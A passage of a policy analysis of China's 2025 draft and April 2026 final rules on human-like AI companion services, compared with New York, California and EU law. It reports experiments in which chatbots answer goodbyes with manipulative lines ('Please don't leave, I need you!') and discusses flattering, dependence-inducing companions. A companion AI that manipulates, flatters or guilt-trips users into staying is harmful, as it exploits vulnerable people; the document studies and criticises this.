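De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot called Jessie for fifteen minutes and then send a goodbye. Each group got a different reply, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, another 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. The last column gives that rating on a scale of 0 to 100.

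| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Would give up the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint of something to miss ("I want to say one more thing") | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint (grabs the user's arm) | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond ("I didn't even get an answer!") | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
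| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral farewell did. The paper's headline claim that manipulation raised engagement "up to 14×" refers to the number of messages, and the baseline was very low because most people who got a neutral farewell left. The needy reply added about 26 seconds. Hinting that the user would miss something had a large effect by the usual standards of psychology (about one standard deviation in time and 1.3 in messages), while the needy reply had a modest effect of about 0.4 for both.

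Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages in every group. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt did not measurably explain it either, perhaps because participants had met the chatbot only fifteen minutes earlier. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after the goodbye. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to go, and many stayed only to be polite. This is probably the closest the study comes to an induced "unreasonable decision", since people were acting against a wish they had just stated.

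Another experiment, with 1,160 people, tested the hint after either five or fifteen minutes of conversation and found no difference. Article 17's prompt after two hours can't help a user whom the app has already delayed after five minutes, and it may lead users to say goodbye more often, which is when these replies appear.

The table's last column suggests that a regulator relying on complaints would tend to miss the most effective tactic. Draft Article 20 requires providers to handle complaints, and the security assessment covers them. People strongly disliked the grabbing and the pleading, and would presumably complain about them. The hint kept people longest, but they were no readier to give up the app over it than over a neutral farewell.

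The study has limits as evidence for items 4 to 6. It measured seconds and messages, not damage to anyone's mental health, dignity or relationships. The participants were paid American adults in a single session, so it is weak evidence about teenagers, Chinese users, or someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year. Pleading could well be more powerful after a long attachment than it was with strangers. The researchers also could not tell whether the apps' replies came from developers' instructions, from training, or from a side effect the developers had never noticed, which is the decisive question under Article 9.

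Still, the audit is inexpensive and anyone can repeat it. A provincial CAC office could send 200 goodbyes to a Chinese app and count the manipulative replies. The national standard on generative AI turned "core socialist values" into lists of test questions, and Singer and Sheehan report that the same standards committee had already invited submissions for a standard to accompany the new rules. A limit on manipulative farewells would be an obvious provision to include in that standard.

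### Dependence and flattery

There is less evidence on dependence, and it is mixed. Earlier experiments by De Freitas and other colleagues found that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness, which is a reason not to assume that every attachment is harmful. But when Replika removed erotic role play from its app, users reported something like grief. Such reactions help explain why Article 9 covers the end of a service as well as its design, and why Article 19 requires providers to give notice before withdrawing a feature.

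辛 cites research on Replika users which found that people tend to become attached to the chatbot when they are distressed or lack human company. A survey showing that dependent users are lonelier than others would therefore be weak evidence under item 4.

Experiments on flattery avoid this problem by assigning people to different chatbots. The most relevant is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in 2026. According to 董 and 汪, it found that chatbots that agreed with users strengthened their existing views and feelings, and could make them less willing to repair a relationship. Someone who has quarrelled with a friend has less reason to apologise if a companion chatbot says they were entirely right.

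Flattery could plausibly cause the damage in item 4 without threats, lies or pleading. But being less willing to apologise after one conversation is much less serious than a broken friendship. Flattery is also hard to fit under the methods named in items 5 and 6, since the user enjoys it and may have asked for it. 辛 reads Articles 7 and 9 together as limits on flattering design. Article 9 supports that reading better, because a regulator doesn't have to find a damaged relationship before asking why a company rewarded its model for agreeing with people.

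### A companion that says "don't leave me"

Suppose a woman tells her virtual boyfriend at one in the morning that she is going to bed. It answers, "Don't leave me. You're all I have," and she stays for another forty minutes.

The reply is a plea and promises nothing, so it isn't a false promise under item 4. If the companion had also offered to reveal a secret it didn't have in return, that would be a false promise, though forty minutes is hardly a serious effect on her behaviour. One late night doesn't damage a relationship either. The case would change if the companion pleaded like this whenever she mentioned dinner with her husband, and she began to cancel the dinners. The repeated pleas would be in the log, and her husband could confirm the cancellations.

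To apply item 5, an official would have to find harm to her dignity or mental health, and one tired morning is not enough, even though the companion's pleading is emotional manipulation in the ordinary sense. If she had told the companion about her insomnia and panic attacks, and it had kept pleading every night for two months while they got worse, her medical records and the chat log together would make a serious case.

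For item 6, the decision at issue is to stay up, which is the opposite of what she had just decided. Whether staying up was unreasonable depends on facts the provider may not know, such as when she has to be at work. The case would be much stronger if she had spent money. If the companion said it was afraid of the dark and she bought it a virtual lamp two minutes later, there would be a payment record of her decision, and the plea would look very much like an emotional trap.

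Whether the company violated Article 9 depends on where the sentence came from. An instruction in the system prompt to make departing users feel guilty would prove a violation. A test in which the company tried several farewells and kept the one that held users longest would come close to proving one. If instead another user wrote the character as clingy, or the model learned the line from romantic fiction, the company had no forbidden objective, but it would still have to correct the behaviour once its monitoring detected it.

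Article 18 is by far the simplest to apply. A virtual boyfriend is an emotional companionship service on any reading, even though the draft doesn't define the term. When she asked to leave, the service continued and tried to keep her. No one has to prove harm or examine the company's motives, and two consecutive lines of the log provide most of the evidence. 辛 expects the article to greatly curb manipulative farewells.

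The provider's best defence would be that she never asked the service to stop. Article 18 refers to requests made through buttons, keywords or other means, and "I'm going to bed" is neither a button nor an obvious command. The app's exit button also worked throughout. But software can recognise a goodbye fairly easily, which weakens this defence. De Freitas and colleagues did it with a list of 60 common expressions. If the CAC accepted the defence anyway, a companion could keep pleading with users who say goodnight instead of pressing the exit button.

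## How the draft joined the two kinds of ban, and how it was read

Under the draft, the same provincial office would have handled both emotional manipulation, such as a virtual boyfriend's plea, and prohibited content, such as a separatist slogan. Article 7 forbids harmful examples of both with one "shall not" and does not rank them, and Article 29 sets the same penalties for both. The articles on assessment, filing and reporting join the two kinds of ban more firmly than Article 7's list does, because they determine what a provider must tell the authorities, and about whom.

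### One assessment and one regulator

The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and the CAC used it in both senses. In Article 9, the 安全 capabilities required of providers include protecting mental health and warning of dependence. In Article 21, the 安全 assessment also covers threats to the nation. English translators have to choose one word each time, so the two aims look more separate in translation than in Chinese. *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a Fudan University article on the final measures, still lists information security and emotional dependence side by side among the risks of human-like AI services.

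Article 21 lists five occasions for a security assessment. Three are a launch, a major technical change and reaching the user thresholds. The fourth is when a running service may affect national security, the public interest or the lawful rights of individuals and organisations, or when it lacks safety measures. That clause covers both an app that spreads separatist material and an app that pushes its users towards self-harm. The fifth is any other occasion the CAC sets. 贾 and 龙 thought the user numbers were easy to check, but that the meaning of "may affect national security" was open to argument. They also found no exemptions from the assessment.

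Article 22 lists what the assessment must concentrate on, and most of it concerns users:

- how many there are, how old they are and how long they use the service;
- how the provider spots high-risk tendencies, handles emergencies and brings in a human operator;
- complaints, and how the provider responds to them;
- how it carries out Articles 8 to 20;
- what it has done about major risks found since the last assessment.

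Article 22 does not list Article 7, but it does list two other articles that affect political content. Article 8 requires systems for reviewing what the service publishes, with enough staff and technology to manage content. Article 10 requires training data consistent with the core socialist values. A provider would therefore have used the same report to tell the provincial office how it helped suicidal users and how it kept out banned content.

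The provincial CAC office would review these reports in writing every year. It could order a provider that had skipped an assessment to carry one out, and could inspect the company's premises if necessary. Providers would also file their algorithms under the 2022 provisions, and the CAC would check those filings annually. If officials found a fairly serious risk of either kind, they could summon the head of the company for a talk. Other departments would have powers in their own fields, and the CAC would coordinate them.

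Dealing with one regulator is cheaper for companies than dealing with two, each with its own forms. But the draft doesn't tell officials how to divide their attention between the two kinds of ban. The CAC has policed political content since 2011 and has much less practice judging whether a chatbot has damaged someone's marriage, so its provincial offices probably won't give both subjects equal care at first.

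### Article 23 and the user as a risk

Article 23 applies when a provider discovers that a user has a 重大安全隐患, a "major safety hazard" or "major security risk". The provider must restrict the user's functions, or suspend or end their service. It must also keep the relevant records and report to the authorities. The draft does not define the phrase, and 贾 and 龙 observed that the duty to report depends largely on how one reads it.

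The draft's wording could describe a user who is in danger, such as a teenager planning suicide, or one who poses a danger, such as a man asking for help with a bomb. From the state's point of view, someone who keeps requesting separatist leaflets also poses a danger.

The required measures make more sense for dangerous users than for users who are themselves at risk. Cutting a suicidal teenager off from her AI companion could remove the only thing she confides in, and Article 11 already provides for a human operator and a call to her guardian. So the CAC probably had mainly dangerous users in mind. But Article 9 also treats mental health as a matter of 安全 (safety or security), and a provider that guessed wrong could face a penalty, so a cautious one would report both kinds of user.

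Article 23 does not name the authority that receives the report or require the provider to tell the user about it. It also offers no appeal to a user whom the provider wrongly reports, although Article 12 allows an appeal by a user whom the system wrongly identifies as a minor. The CAC revised both the reporting duty and the assessment in the final measures.

### What emotion monitoring would record

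To comply with Article 11, a provider would need software that scores conversations for distress and dependence. The provider would have to keep some of those scores, because dependence shows up over weeks rather than in one message. It would also have to set a threshold for stepping in, and link the account to a real person so that it could help them. The 2022 deep synthesis provisions already require providers to verify users' identities.

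The same system could serve political control with few changes. Engineers who can train software to recognise despair after a bereavement could use different examples to train it to recognise anger at local officials, then change who receives the alert. The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* describes the duty as "a new layer of psychological monitoring". Policy Circle's *AI regulation*, which generally welcomes the draft, warns that companies and others can exploit emotional data for price discrimination, targeted persuasion or political influence.

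Article 11 would have extended the state's reach by adding a record of each user's state of mind. It would not have opened any new conversations to providers, which have had to screen users' messages for banned content since 2023. Keyword filters already find users who type forbidden slogans, but a history of dependence scores would also show which users trust the chatbot most and might be easiest to influence. The draft does not ask providers to assess anyone's political attitudes, so the worry is about what the system could do later.

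Better protection may also require more monitoring. 董 and 汪 criticise the final measures for identifying vulnerable people by a single standard, and propose adding mental condition. This is sensible, since a depressed man of 35 may need more help than a cheerful woman of 70. But to apply the added standard, a provider would have to work out which users are mentally ill.

The draft's privacy rules mostly limit how companies share users' data and protect that data from theft. Providers must encrypt chats, control access to them and let users delete their history. They may not pass chats to third parties without consent. Article 11 allows providers to assess users' emotions only "on the premise of" protecting privacy, but does not explain what that requires.

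These rules would do much less to keep the information from the authorities. The ban on sharing does not apply where the law provides otherwise, and the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give technical support to the police and state security. A user's right to delete chats is also hard to reconcile with Article 23, which requires the provider to keep records of risky users. The draft leaves unclear whether "user interaction data" includes the provider's own conclusion that someone is depressed, and how long the provider may keep that conclusion. The Personal Information Protection Law would help a little, because it limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose.

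Families could face the same problem on a smaller scale. Guardians would receive alerts and summaries of a minor's use, and could ask the provider to delete the chats. Geopolitechs gives the example of a 16-year-old who has confided in a virtual companion for years, and whose parent then emails the company to ask it to erase the whole history. The parent may be right to worry, but the child would lose something that mattered to them without having a say.

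### A grieving user asks for a prayer

Suppose a 58-year-old woman whose son has died asks her AI companion to pray with her and tell her that she will see him again. She is a Protestant and worships with a group that meets in a flat and has never registered with the authorities.

The companion has at least four possible replies:

| Reply | Effect on her | Risk under the content bans |
|---|---|---|
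| Prays with her | Comforts her, but may deepen her reliance on the app | High: an unlicensed provider may be conducting religious activity online |
| Explains what Christians believe about death | Helps somewhat | Moderate: publishing religious knowledge online also requires a licence |
| Suggests she call someone from her church | Probably best, because it leads her back to people | Low for a registered church, higher for hers |
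| Declines to discuss religion and gives a helpline number | May feel like a rejection | Very low |

If the provider cared only about her welfare, it would probably choose the third reply, perhaps after a few words of comfort. Item 4 of Article 7 and the ban on replacing social interaction in Article 9 favour that reply. Item 1 favours the fourth reply, as does the ban on hinting at suicide, because a promise that she will see her son again could sound like an invitation to suicide. The fourth reply also arguably satisfies Article 11, which calls for soothing words and an offer of professional help. A company that wanted to avoid trouble would choose the fourth reply, and officials would probably not object.

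Suppose she writes, "I just want to be with him." The provider can't tell whether she means suicide. If it decides she is a major safety risk and reports her under Article 23, it must also preserve the relevant records, in which she has named the people who pray with her and the flat where they meet. A report intended to save her life could therefore lead the authorities to an unregistered religious group. Article 23 doesn't require the provider to remove those details, but it could, and the Personal Information Protection Law gives it a reason to because it classes religious belief as sensitive.

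Most grieving users would never reach that point, because few providers would report ordinary sorrow. The choice between the third and fourth replies would come up far more often.

### Xin Yanyan's case for building in values

Xin Yanyan (辛), the Fudan researcher, gives the fullest defence of the Chinese approach, comparing the draft with the New York and California laws. Xin describes the American approach as procedural defence based on individual rational choice. In Xin's account, it treats AI as a neutral tool and lets adults who know they are talking to a machine decide how close to get, with legal intervention only in extreme cases such as suicide.

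Xin (辛) thinks this misjudges how people become dependent on a companion. *我们还是理性人吗？* ("Are we still rational people?"), a 2026 report by Xin and colleagues, develops the point. Consent works fairly well for a product whose risks a buyer can see in advance. With a companion, the risk builds up after the user has agreed, and it affects the judgement the user would need to leave.

辛 argues that users' choices cannot be the only legal standard, and that their place in a network of relationships and a system of social values also matters. On this view, an AI companion may comfort people but must not weaken their ties to others. Developers therefore have to build values into the technology, an approach known as "value sensitive design". 辛 reads the draft's rules on training data, manipulative design and emergency contacts as parts of this approach.

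An obvious objection is that someone has to choose the values, and here the state has chosen them. A defender can fairly answer that no companion is neutral. When engineers reward an app for long conversations, they build in the value that the user should stay, which the company chose for its own benefit. 辛 concedes that people's values differ and conflict, which makes it hard to align AI with them.

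Another objection is that the approach lets companies and officials overrule adults. The reply is that a dependent user has already lost some freedom, so an interruption may restore more autonomy than it takes away. That seems right for someone who has tried and failed to leave an app, but it is much less convincing for a widower who knows what his companion is and likes it. 辛 accepts that regulators still have to balance autonomy and protection.

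A larger gap in the argument is that it supports only some of the draft's values. It explains why the law might ban designs that isolate people, but not why protecting a lonely user requires a ban on harming national honour. 辛 mentions the older bans only in passing, as the prohibited content of traditional internet governance. Value sensitive design doesn't fill the gap either, because it normally starts by finding out what the people affected by a technology care about, whereas Article 10 sets the values in advance.

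The July 2026 report makes the gap easier to see. 辛 and colleagues recommend four kinds of protection there:

- recognising signs of a harmful relationship, such as exclusive dependence or isolation from other people;
- assessing risk throughout a long conversation;
- adding friction, such as cooling-off periods, limits on late-night use and referral to a human;
- keeping track of how the system behaves, so that others can review and correct it.

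A regulator could adopt all four without banning any political or religious content.

### The worry about censorship

Nobody seems to have argued the opposite at similar length, but several writers made parts of the case. 贾 and 龙 concluded at the end of December 2025 that AI companions' content would become less free and more closely supervised. IBTimes UK's *China Cracks Down on AI* linked the draft to questions about censorship and described a move from content safety to emotional and psychological oversight. Gizmodo's *Draft Chinese AI Rules Outline ‘Core Socialist Values’* noted that the CAC had written the rules in general terms rather than legal language.

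A provider can be punished for a banned reply even if nobody at the company wrote it, but the draft doesn't penalize refusing a lawful conversation. So every vague term gives providers a reason to block more than the CAC asked for. Tests of Chinese models on political questions suggest that developers already do this under the older bans. Items 4 to 6 would give them the same incentive in conversations about private life.

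An AI companion might tell a woman whose husband hits her that she deserves better, and help her plan to leave. This is good advice, but it ends a marriage, and item 4 bans services that damage relationships. A companion might also sympathise with a man who has lost his house to a development project, and who then travels to Beijing to petition the central government. An official who disliked petitioners could call the trip an unreasonable decision and the sympathy an emotional trap.

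A fair reading of item 6 would protect the second companion, because honest sympathy is neither manipulation nor a trap. But providers also have to plan for unfair readings, and they would find it easier to make the companion change the subject whenever a user mentions divorce or petitions.

"National security" and "social order" already cover almost any political content the CAC might want to suppress, so defenders of the draft could reply that it hardly needs new terms for censorship. But the older bans barely cover advice on marriage, work or money, where the newer ones would apply.

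They could also reply that technical standards will make the terms precise. Singer and Sheehan describe this as China's usual method, in which the regulator writes a general rule and a standards committee later works out the tests, as it did for the core socialist values. In their view, the method can produce flexible and sophisticated rules if officials do it well, but vague rules with overly prescriptive compliance demands if they do it badly.

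A good standard would answer much of the criticism. For example, it could state that advising someone to leave a violent partner does not count as damaging relationships under item 4. But the committee's standard on generative AI requires far more test questions on national security than on mental health, so the committee may not put much effort into such exceptions.

### The political clauses as routine

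Many legal and policy analysts instead saw the user protections as the substance of the draft and the political bans as standard text. In February 2026, Singer and Sheehan saw a significant expansion of Chinese AI governance "well beyond" its early focus on content controls. In April, Mayer Brown told clients that the draft went beyond traditional content restrictions to address risks specific to interactive AI. Policy Circle thought the draft closed a gap by regulating how AI interacts with people as well as what it produces.

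The history of the two kinds of ban supports this view. Items 1 to 3 repeat rules that providers already had to follow, so deleting them would have changed very little. The user protections have a separate origin, which Singer and Sheehan trace to China's campaigns against internet and gaming addiction. Those campaigns produced strict limits on minors' gaming time, a ban on phones during school and a "minor mode" that parents can switch on. The 2023 rules on generative AI contained a vague call to combat addiction, but the authorities did not follow it up. The draft was their first serious attempt to apply the campaigns' methods to AI.

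Companies' complaints suggest the same thing. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, translates a commentary by Chen He, who manages data compliance at a large Chinese securities firm. Chen expected AI companies to object collectively to the burden, and was most concerned about users' consent to training. The existing national standard lets a company train on users' chats by default if users can reach the opt-out setting within four clicks, but the draft would have required each user's separate consent. Chen showed readers the opt-out screen of ByteDance's assistant Doubao and asked whether they would agree to training if the app requested it as soon as they opened it.

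Ding also predicted that the CAC would weaken a political clause, the duty to train on data reflecting the core socialist values, because officials would find it very hard to enforce. There was a precedent in the generative AI rules. The April 2023 draft required companies to ensure that their training data was true and accurate, but the final version only asked them to take effective measures to improve it.

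Critics can object that a routine ban still has effects. The grieving woman's companion would avoid her prayer whether the ban on illegal religious activities was new or twenty years old. Analysts who call the political clauses routine can fairly answer that the draft did not create this problem, and that a separate law on emotional harm would not have removed it because the older rules would still apply.

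The routine reading explains the wording of Article 7 very well, but it explains the reporting system in Article 23 and the shared assessment less well. There the draft gave new information about users' emotions to a regulator that also enforces the political bans, which no earlier rule had done.

If pressure from companies changes the text, it is more likely to weaken the protections for users than those for the state. A Chinese company can argue openly that separate consent is too expensive or that human operators are impractical, but it can hardly argue that a ban on endangering national security is too strict. Singer and Sheehan named the consent rule as a prime candidate for softening or removal.

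### New York, California and the European Union

Other governments have tried to protect users of AI companions without putting political bans in the same law. The table compares the two American laws with the manipulation provisions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act.

| | New York | California (SB 243) | EU AI Act, Article 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rules | Companions must have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services; notice that the user is not talking to a human, at the start and every three hours | Protocol against suicide and self-harm content; notice where a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques, and exploiting vulnerability, where they materially distort behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm |
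| Who benefits | All personal users in the state | All users, with extra rules for known minors: break reminders every three hours and limits on sexual content | Everyone; the vulnerability ban covers age, disability and social or economic situation |
| Enforcement | State attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Lawsuits by injured users; actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is higher | National authorities; up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
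| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 2 February 2025, with fines from August 2025 |

Both American laws were in force when 辛 and colleagues reviewed them in July 2026, except for one part of California's. Starting in July 2027, companies must report each year to the state's suicide prevention office on how often they referred users to crisis services.

Neither state bans emotional manipulation, false promises or damage to relationships. Both states' original bills were more ambitious. New York's first version also covered physical and financial harm to other people, and let injured users sue. The legislature narrowed the bill's scope to suicide and self-harm and gave enforcement to the attorney general. Fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

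California's first version included the anti-addiction clause on unpredictable rewards for minors and a requirement for outside audits. The legislature deleted both. The state's chamber of commerce and two technology trade groups had argued that audits would be costly and might not make anyone safer. The legislature kept users' right to sue, which the industry had also fought.

The two states left values out of their laws and ended up with thin protection, while China included them and proposed much more. 辛 could use this history as evidence, but the lack of political bans did not make the American laws thin. 辛 and colleagues themselves point to industry pressure and to the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In 2024 the Supreme Court indicated that the amendment also protects how platforms select and arrange content. A law on how a chatbot may talk to adults could face a similar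 challenge, although a federal judge in the Character.AI case declined in May 2025 to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

American law also does more to address addiction than the two companion laws do on their own. California restricts addictive social media feeds for minors, and a federal appeals court largely upheld those limits in September 2025. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and YouTube to pay $6 million to a young woman over the design of their platforms. Similar lawsuits against companion apps might eventually achieve some of what the deleted clause was meant to achieve.

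The EU is a better test, because its ban on manipulation covers adults and applies whether or not suicide is involved. Article 5 of the AI Act also lists that ban with bans of other kinds, but several of those limit the power of authorities over individuals. They include bans on social scoring, on most live facial recognition by police in public places, and on systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act would not stop a companion app from assessing its user's mood at home, but it doesn't require the app to do so, whereas the draft would have required it.

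Article 5 has high thresholds, however. Designing a companion to hook its users does not meet them by itself, so Geopolitechs goes too far in saying that such a companion would clearly break the article. Forty minutes of lost sleep, for example, would hardly count as significant harm. Chinese officials could act on lesser harms under the draft, but the limit was less clear.

A legislature can ban emotional manipulation without banning rumours or illegal religious activities in the same text. All three jurisdictions have other laws on subjects such as defamation and incitement to crime, and China had its own list of banned content long before the draft. The CAC could have left that list in its existing rules. Singer and Sheehan think the resemblance between some of the Chinese and Californian rules may not be a coincidence, because Chinese policymakers follow American regulation closely and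 adapt what they find useful. If so, the CAC borrowed protective rules that California had written without adding political bans.

Enforcement is harder to compare, since nobody has tested either the Chinese or the Californian model at scale. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger threats. Most of the harms in items 4 to 6 are harms to individuals. A Californian who can prove an injury from a breach of SB 243 can sue the company without waiting for a regulator to act. A user in Shanghai could have complained to the provider under Article 20 of the draft, or sued under general law such as the Civil Code. Only the authorities could have enforced the draft itself, and the provincial office handling her case would also have been checking the same app for separatist content.

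## What the final measures of April 2026 changed

The CAC rewrote much of the draft between the end of the comment period in January 2026 and the release of the final measures on 10 April. It lengthened the bans on political content and attached new conditions to several bans that protect users. It also narrowed the range of services covered, dropped the duty to report risky users and added fines.

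The prohibitions moved from Article 7 to Article 8. The table compares shortened wording from the CAC's Chinese text of the draft with shortened wording from the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation of the final version, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

| Subject | Draft Article 7 | Final Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity covered | Providing and using a service | Providing a service |
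| State and public order | Items 1 to 3: national security, honour and interests; ethnic unity; illegal religious activities; rumours that disrupt economic and social order; obscenity, gambling, violence and inciting crime; insult and defamation | Item 1: much the same list, plus subversion, separatism, terrorism, extremism, "historical nihilism", content contrary to core socialist values, and stirring up conflict between groups |
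| False promises | Item 4: those that seriously affect users' behaviour | No equivalent |
| Relationships | Item 4: services that damage social relationships | Item 5: excessively flattering users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, damaging users' real relationships |
| Self-harm and verbal violence | Item 5: harming users by these means | Item 2: generating content of these kinds |
| Emotional manipulation | Item 5: where it harms dignity and mental health | Item 6: where it induces unreasonable decisions, damaging users' lawful rights |
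| Other ways to induce unreasonable decisions | Item 6: algorithmic manipulation, misleading information, emotional traps | Item 6: "other means", not named |
| Extracting information | Item 7: classified or sensitive information | Item 3: state, work and trade secrets; privacy; personal information |
| Content for minors | No equivalent | Item 4: content that may lead them to copy unsafe behaviour, feel extreme emotions or pick up bad habits |
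| Catch-all | Item 8 | Item 7 |

### More political content, fewer conditions

The 2023 measures on generative AI already contained most of the additions to item 1. The new terms are "historical nihilism" and stirring up conflict between groups.

"Historical nihilism" (历史虚无主义) is the Communist Party's term for accounts of the past that deny or belittle its official history, including the revolution, Mao Zedong's leadership and the deeds of Party heroes. A 2013 Party directive, Document No. 9, listed it among the ideological dangers facing the country, and in 2021 the CAC opened a hotline for reporting it. The final measures do not define it. Suppose a user asks an AI companion playing a history teacher about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. If the companion blames Mao's policies for tens of millions of deaths, its provider is at risk of breaching the measures, even though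 most foreign historians would accept that answer.

Chinese regulators use the phrase about conflict between groups for online hostility between groups such as men and women or people from different regions. The CAC's 2019 rules treated incitement of group or regional discrimination as merely "bad" information. An AI companion that consoles a woman after a break-up by telling her all men are liars might now produce banned content.

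The final measures also treat the core socialist values differently. The draft made them an aim for the "application ecosystem" and a standard for training data. The final version drops them from the article on encouraging new applications and bans content that violates them. The 2023 measures already required providers to uphold the values, but under item 1 a reply that violates them is prohibited even if it fits none of the other bans.

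Read literally, the new wording is a very broad ban, because the values include integrity and friendliness, and even a virtual boyfriend's sarcasm could violate them. In practice, providers will probably keep testing for the kinds of content the national standard for generative AI lists as violations. The new wording matters most for content the standard does not name, such as a companion's steady mockery of patriotism.

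The CAC also removed the draft's condition that a rumour must disrupt economic and social order to be banned. Under the final text, a companion that invents a singer's divorce to amuse one user has arguably broken the ban on spreading rumours, even though it has not disrupted that order.

### Narrower protection for users

The final measures dropped false promises from the list, so the user who turns down a job because a companion promised to meet him at the station has lost his clearest protection. He would have to rely on item 6 and show that the promise amounted to emotional manipulation or something like it, that his decision was unreasonable, and that it damaged his lawful rights. He would probably fail on the last point, since he had no right to a job he never accepted. If he had sent the companion money, he would have a much better case because of his property rights.

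The final measures also narrow the ban on emotional manipulation, mentioning manipulation only in connection with decisions. Under the draft, a chatbot's nightly pleading that made a woman's panic attacks worse could violate item 5. An official could still apply item 2 of the final text, which bans content that harms mental health, but its example is verbal violence, and pleading doesn't fit well with that kind of abuse.

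Other changes help users. Item 2 of the final measures bans *generating content* that encourages, glorifies or hints at suicide. The reference to damaged health now reads as a description of the content, so officials can more easily act on a chat log before anyone is hurt. Item 4, on minors, requires only that content *may* affect their health.

Item 3 replaces the draft's vague "sensitive information" with a list that includes "work secrets" and all personal information. Work secrets are official matters that fall short of state secrets but whose disclosure would cause some harm. The products covered by the rules remember personal details such as birthdays, and Article 12 requires providers to ask users for their age and an emergency contact, so the ban has to mean coaxing or tricking the information out of people.

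### Whether items 5 and 6 require harm

The Chinese text of item 5, which Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) reproduces almost word for word, is 过度迎合用户、诱导情感依赖或者沉迷，损害用户真实人际关系. It lists excessively flattering users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging users' real relationships. No word for "and" or "or" joins these three parts in the Chinese, so it is unclear whether a provider must do all three to break the rule.

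Latham & Watkins put "and" before the last part of the rule, which concerns damage to relationships. City-Yuwa described a sequence in which flattery leads to dependence and damages relationships. *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026), a commentary in Zhejiang Daily, said that services may not excessively flatter users or induce dependence, but left out the damage to relationships. Newspaper commentators often shorten rules, so this is weak evidence of how officials read this one, but many people will have learned it in that form.

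There is also a reading in between, in which a provider breaks the rule if it damages relationships through either flattery or dependence. The choice matters a good deal:

| Case | All three parts required | Damage plus flattery or dependence | Any one part enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion agrees with everything a friendless man says, and he comes to depend on it | No breach | No breach | Breach |
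| A companion tells a woman she is always right; she comes to depend on it and drops her sister | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| A companion makes a woman dependent by jealous pleading, and she stops having dinner with her husband | No breach, because it didn't flatter her | Breach | Breach |
| A companion gives a woman honest advice that helps her leave a violent husband | No breach | No breach | Arguably a breach |

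The middle reading gives the best results. It also fits the punctuation, since the mark between the first two parts (、) normally separates parallel items in a list, while an ordinary comma comes before the part about damage to relationships. The comma isn't conclusive, because commas separate independent bans in item 1. But if damage to relationships were a separate ban, it would cover damage by any means, including good advice. The CAC had just removed a clause with that same scope.

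As the first row shows, item 5 gives the least protection to the people who may need it most, because someone with no friends or family has no real relationships for an app to damage. An official would have to stretch the wording to argue that a companion app damages relationships by preventing new ones.

Item 6 is easier to interpret. Its opening phrase, "through emotional manipulation and other means", cannot stand alone as a ban, so the item most naturally describes manipulation that leads to an unreasonable decision, which then damages the user's lawful rights. On this reading, a companion that says "don't leave me" and keeps a woman up for forty minutes does not break item 6, because it has not damaged her lawful rights. Without the damage requirement, the provider would be liable as soon as an official thought her decision to stay up was unreasonable.

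The requirement of damage also makes the rule harder to misuse. An official who wanted to punish an AI companion's sympathy for a petitioner would now also have to explain how the trip to Beijing damaged the petitioner's own rights, which is hard to do.

Two other articles partly fill the gaps. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce dependence, even if no one is harmed. The draft called these "design objectives", while the final term, "service goals", more clearly includes targets that managers set after launch. Article 10 protects the friendless man if the company wanted him dependent, but proving that is as difficult as before.

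Article 19, on leaving a conversation, is stronger than its predecessor. It covers all human-like interactive services, not just "emotional companionship", and bars providers from obstructing an exit by continuing the interaction. This ban closely matches the behavior of the needy virtual boyfriend. It is still unclear whether "I'm going to bed" counts as a request to leave.

### Which services and users the rules cover

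Singer and Sheehan had found it unclear whether the draft covered only companion apps or nearly every chatbot. The final Article 2 applies only to services that offer *sustained* emotional interaction, including care, companionship and support. It excludes customer service, factual question-and-answer services, work assistants, education and scientific research.

The exclusion applies only if these services do not involve sustained emotional interaction. A homework tutor that a pupil talks to every evening about her parents' divorce is not exempt merely because its provider markets it as education. Duan Zhichao and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, treat duration as the key test and contrast a single customer-service chat with long-term companionship. This test settles the easy cases but is harder to apply to a general assistant with hundreds of millions of users, only some of whom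 confide in it. At least one large provider withdrew its companion features rather than wait to see how the rules would apply.

Article 8 no longer mentions users, but the 2023 measures and the deep synthesis provisions still bind them, so little changes for someone who asks a chatbot for a separatist pamphlet.

For minors, the final measures are stricter than the draft on intimate virtual relationships but looser on consent. The draft would have allowed a 15-year-old to have a virtual girlfriend with a guardian's consent. Article 14 of the final measures bans virtual partners, virtual relatives and similar intimate relationships for everyone under 18. For other human-like services, only children under 14 need a parent's consent, so a 15-year-old can now talk to a virtual friend without it. A talking toy bear that comforts a seven-year-old is lawful if her parents agree, but it probably can't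 be presented as her big brother.

The final text also omits the guardian's right to have a minor's chat history deleted, so a parent cannot rely on these rules to erase a 16-year-old's conversations.

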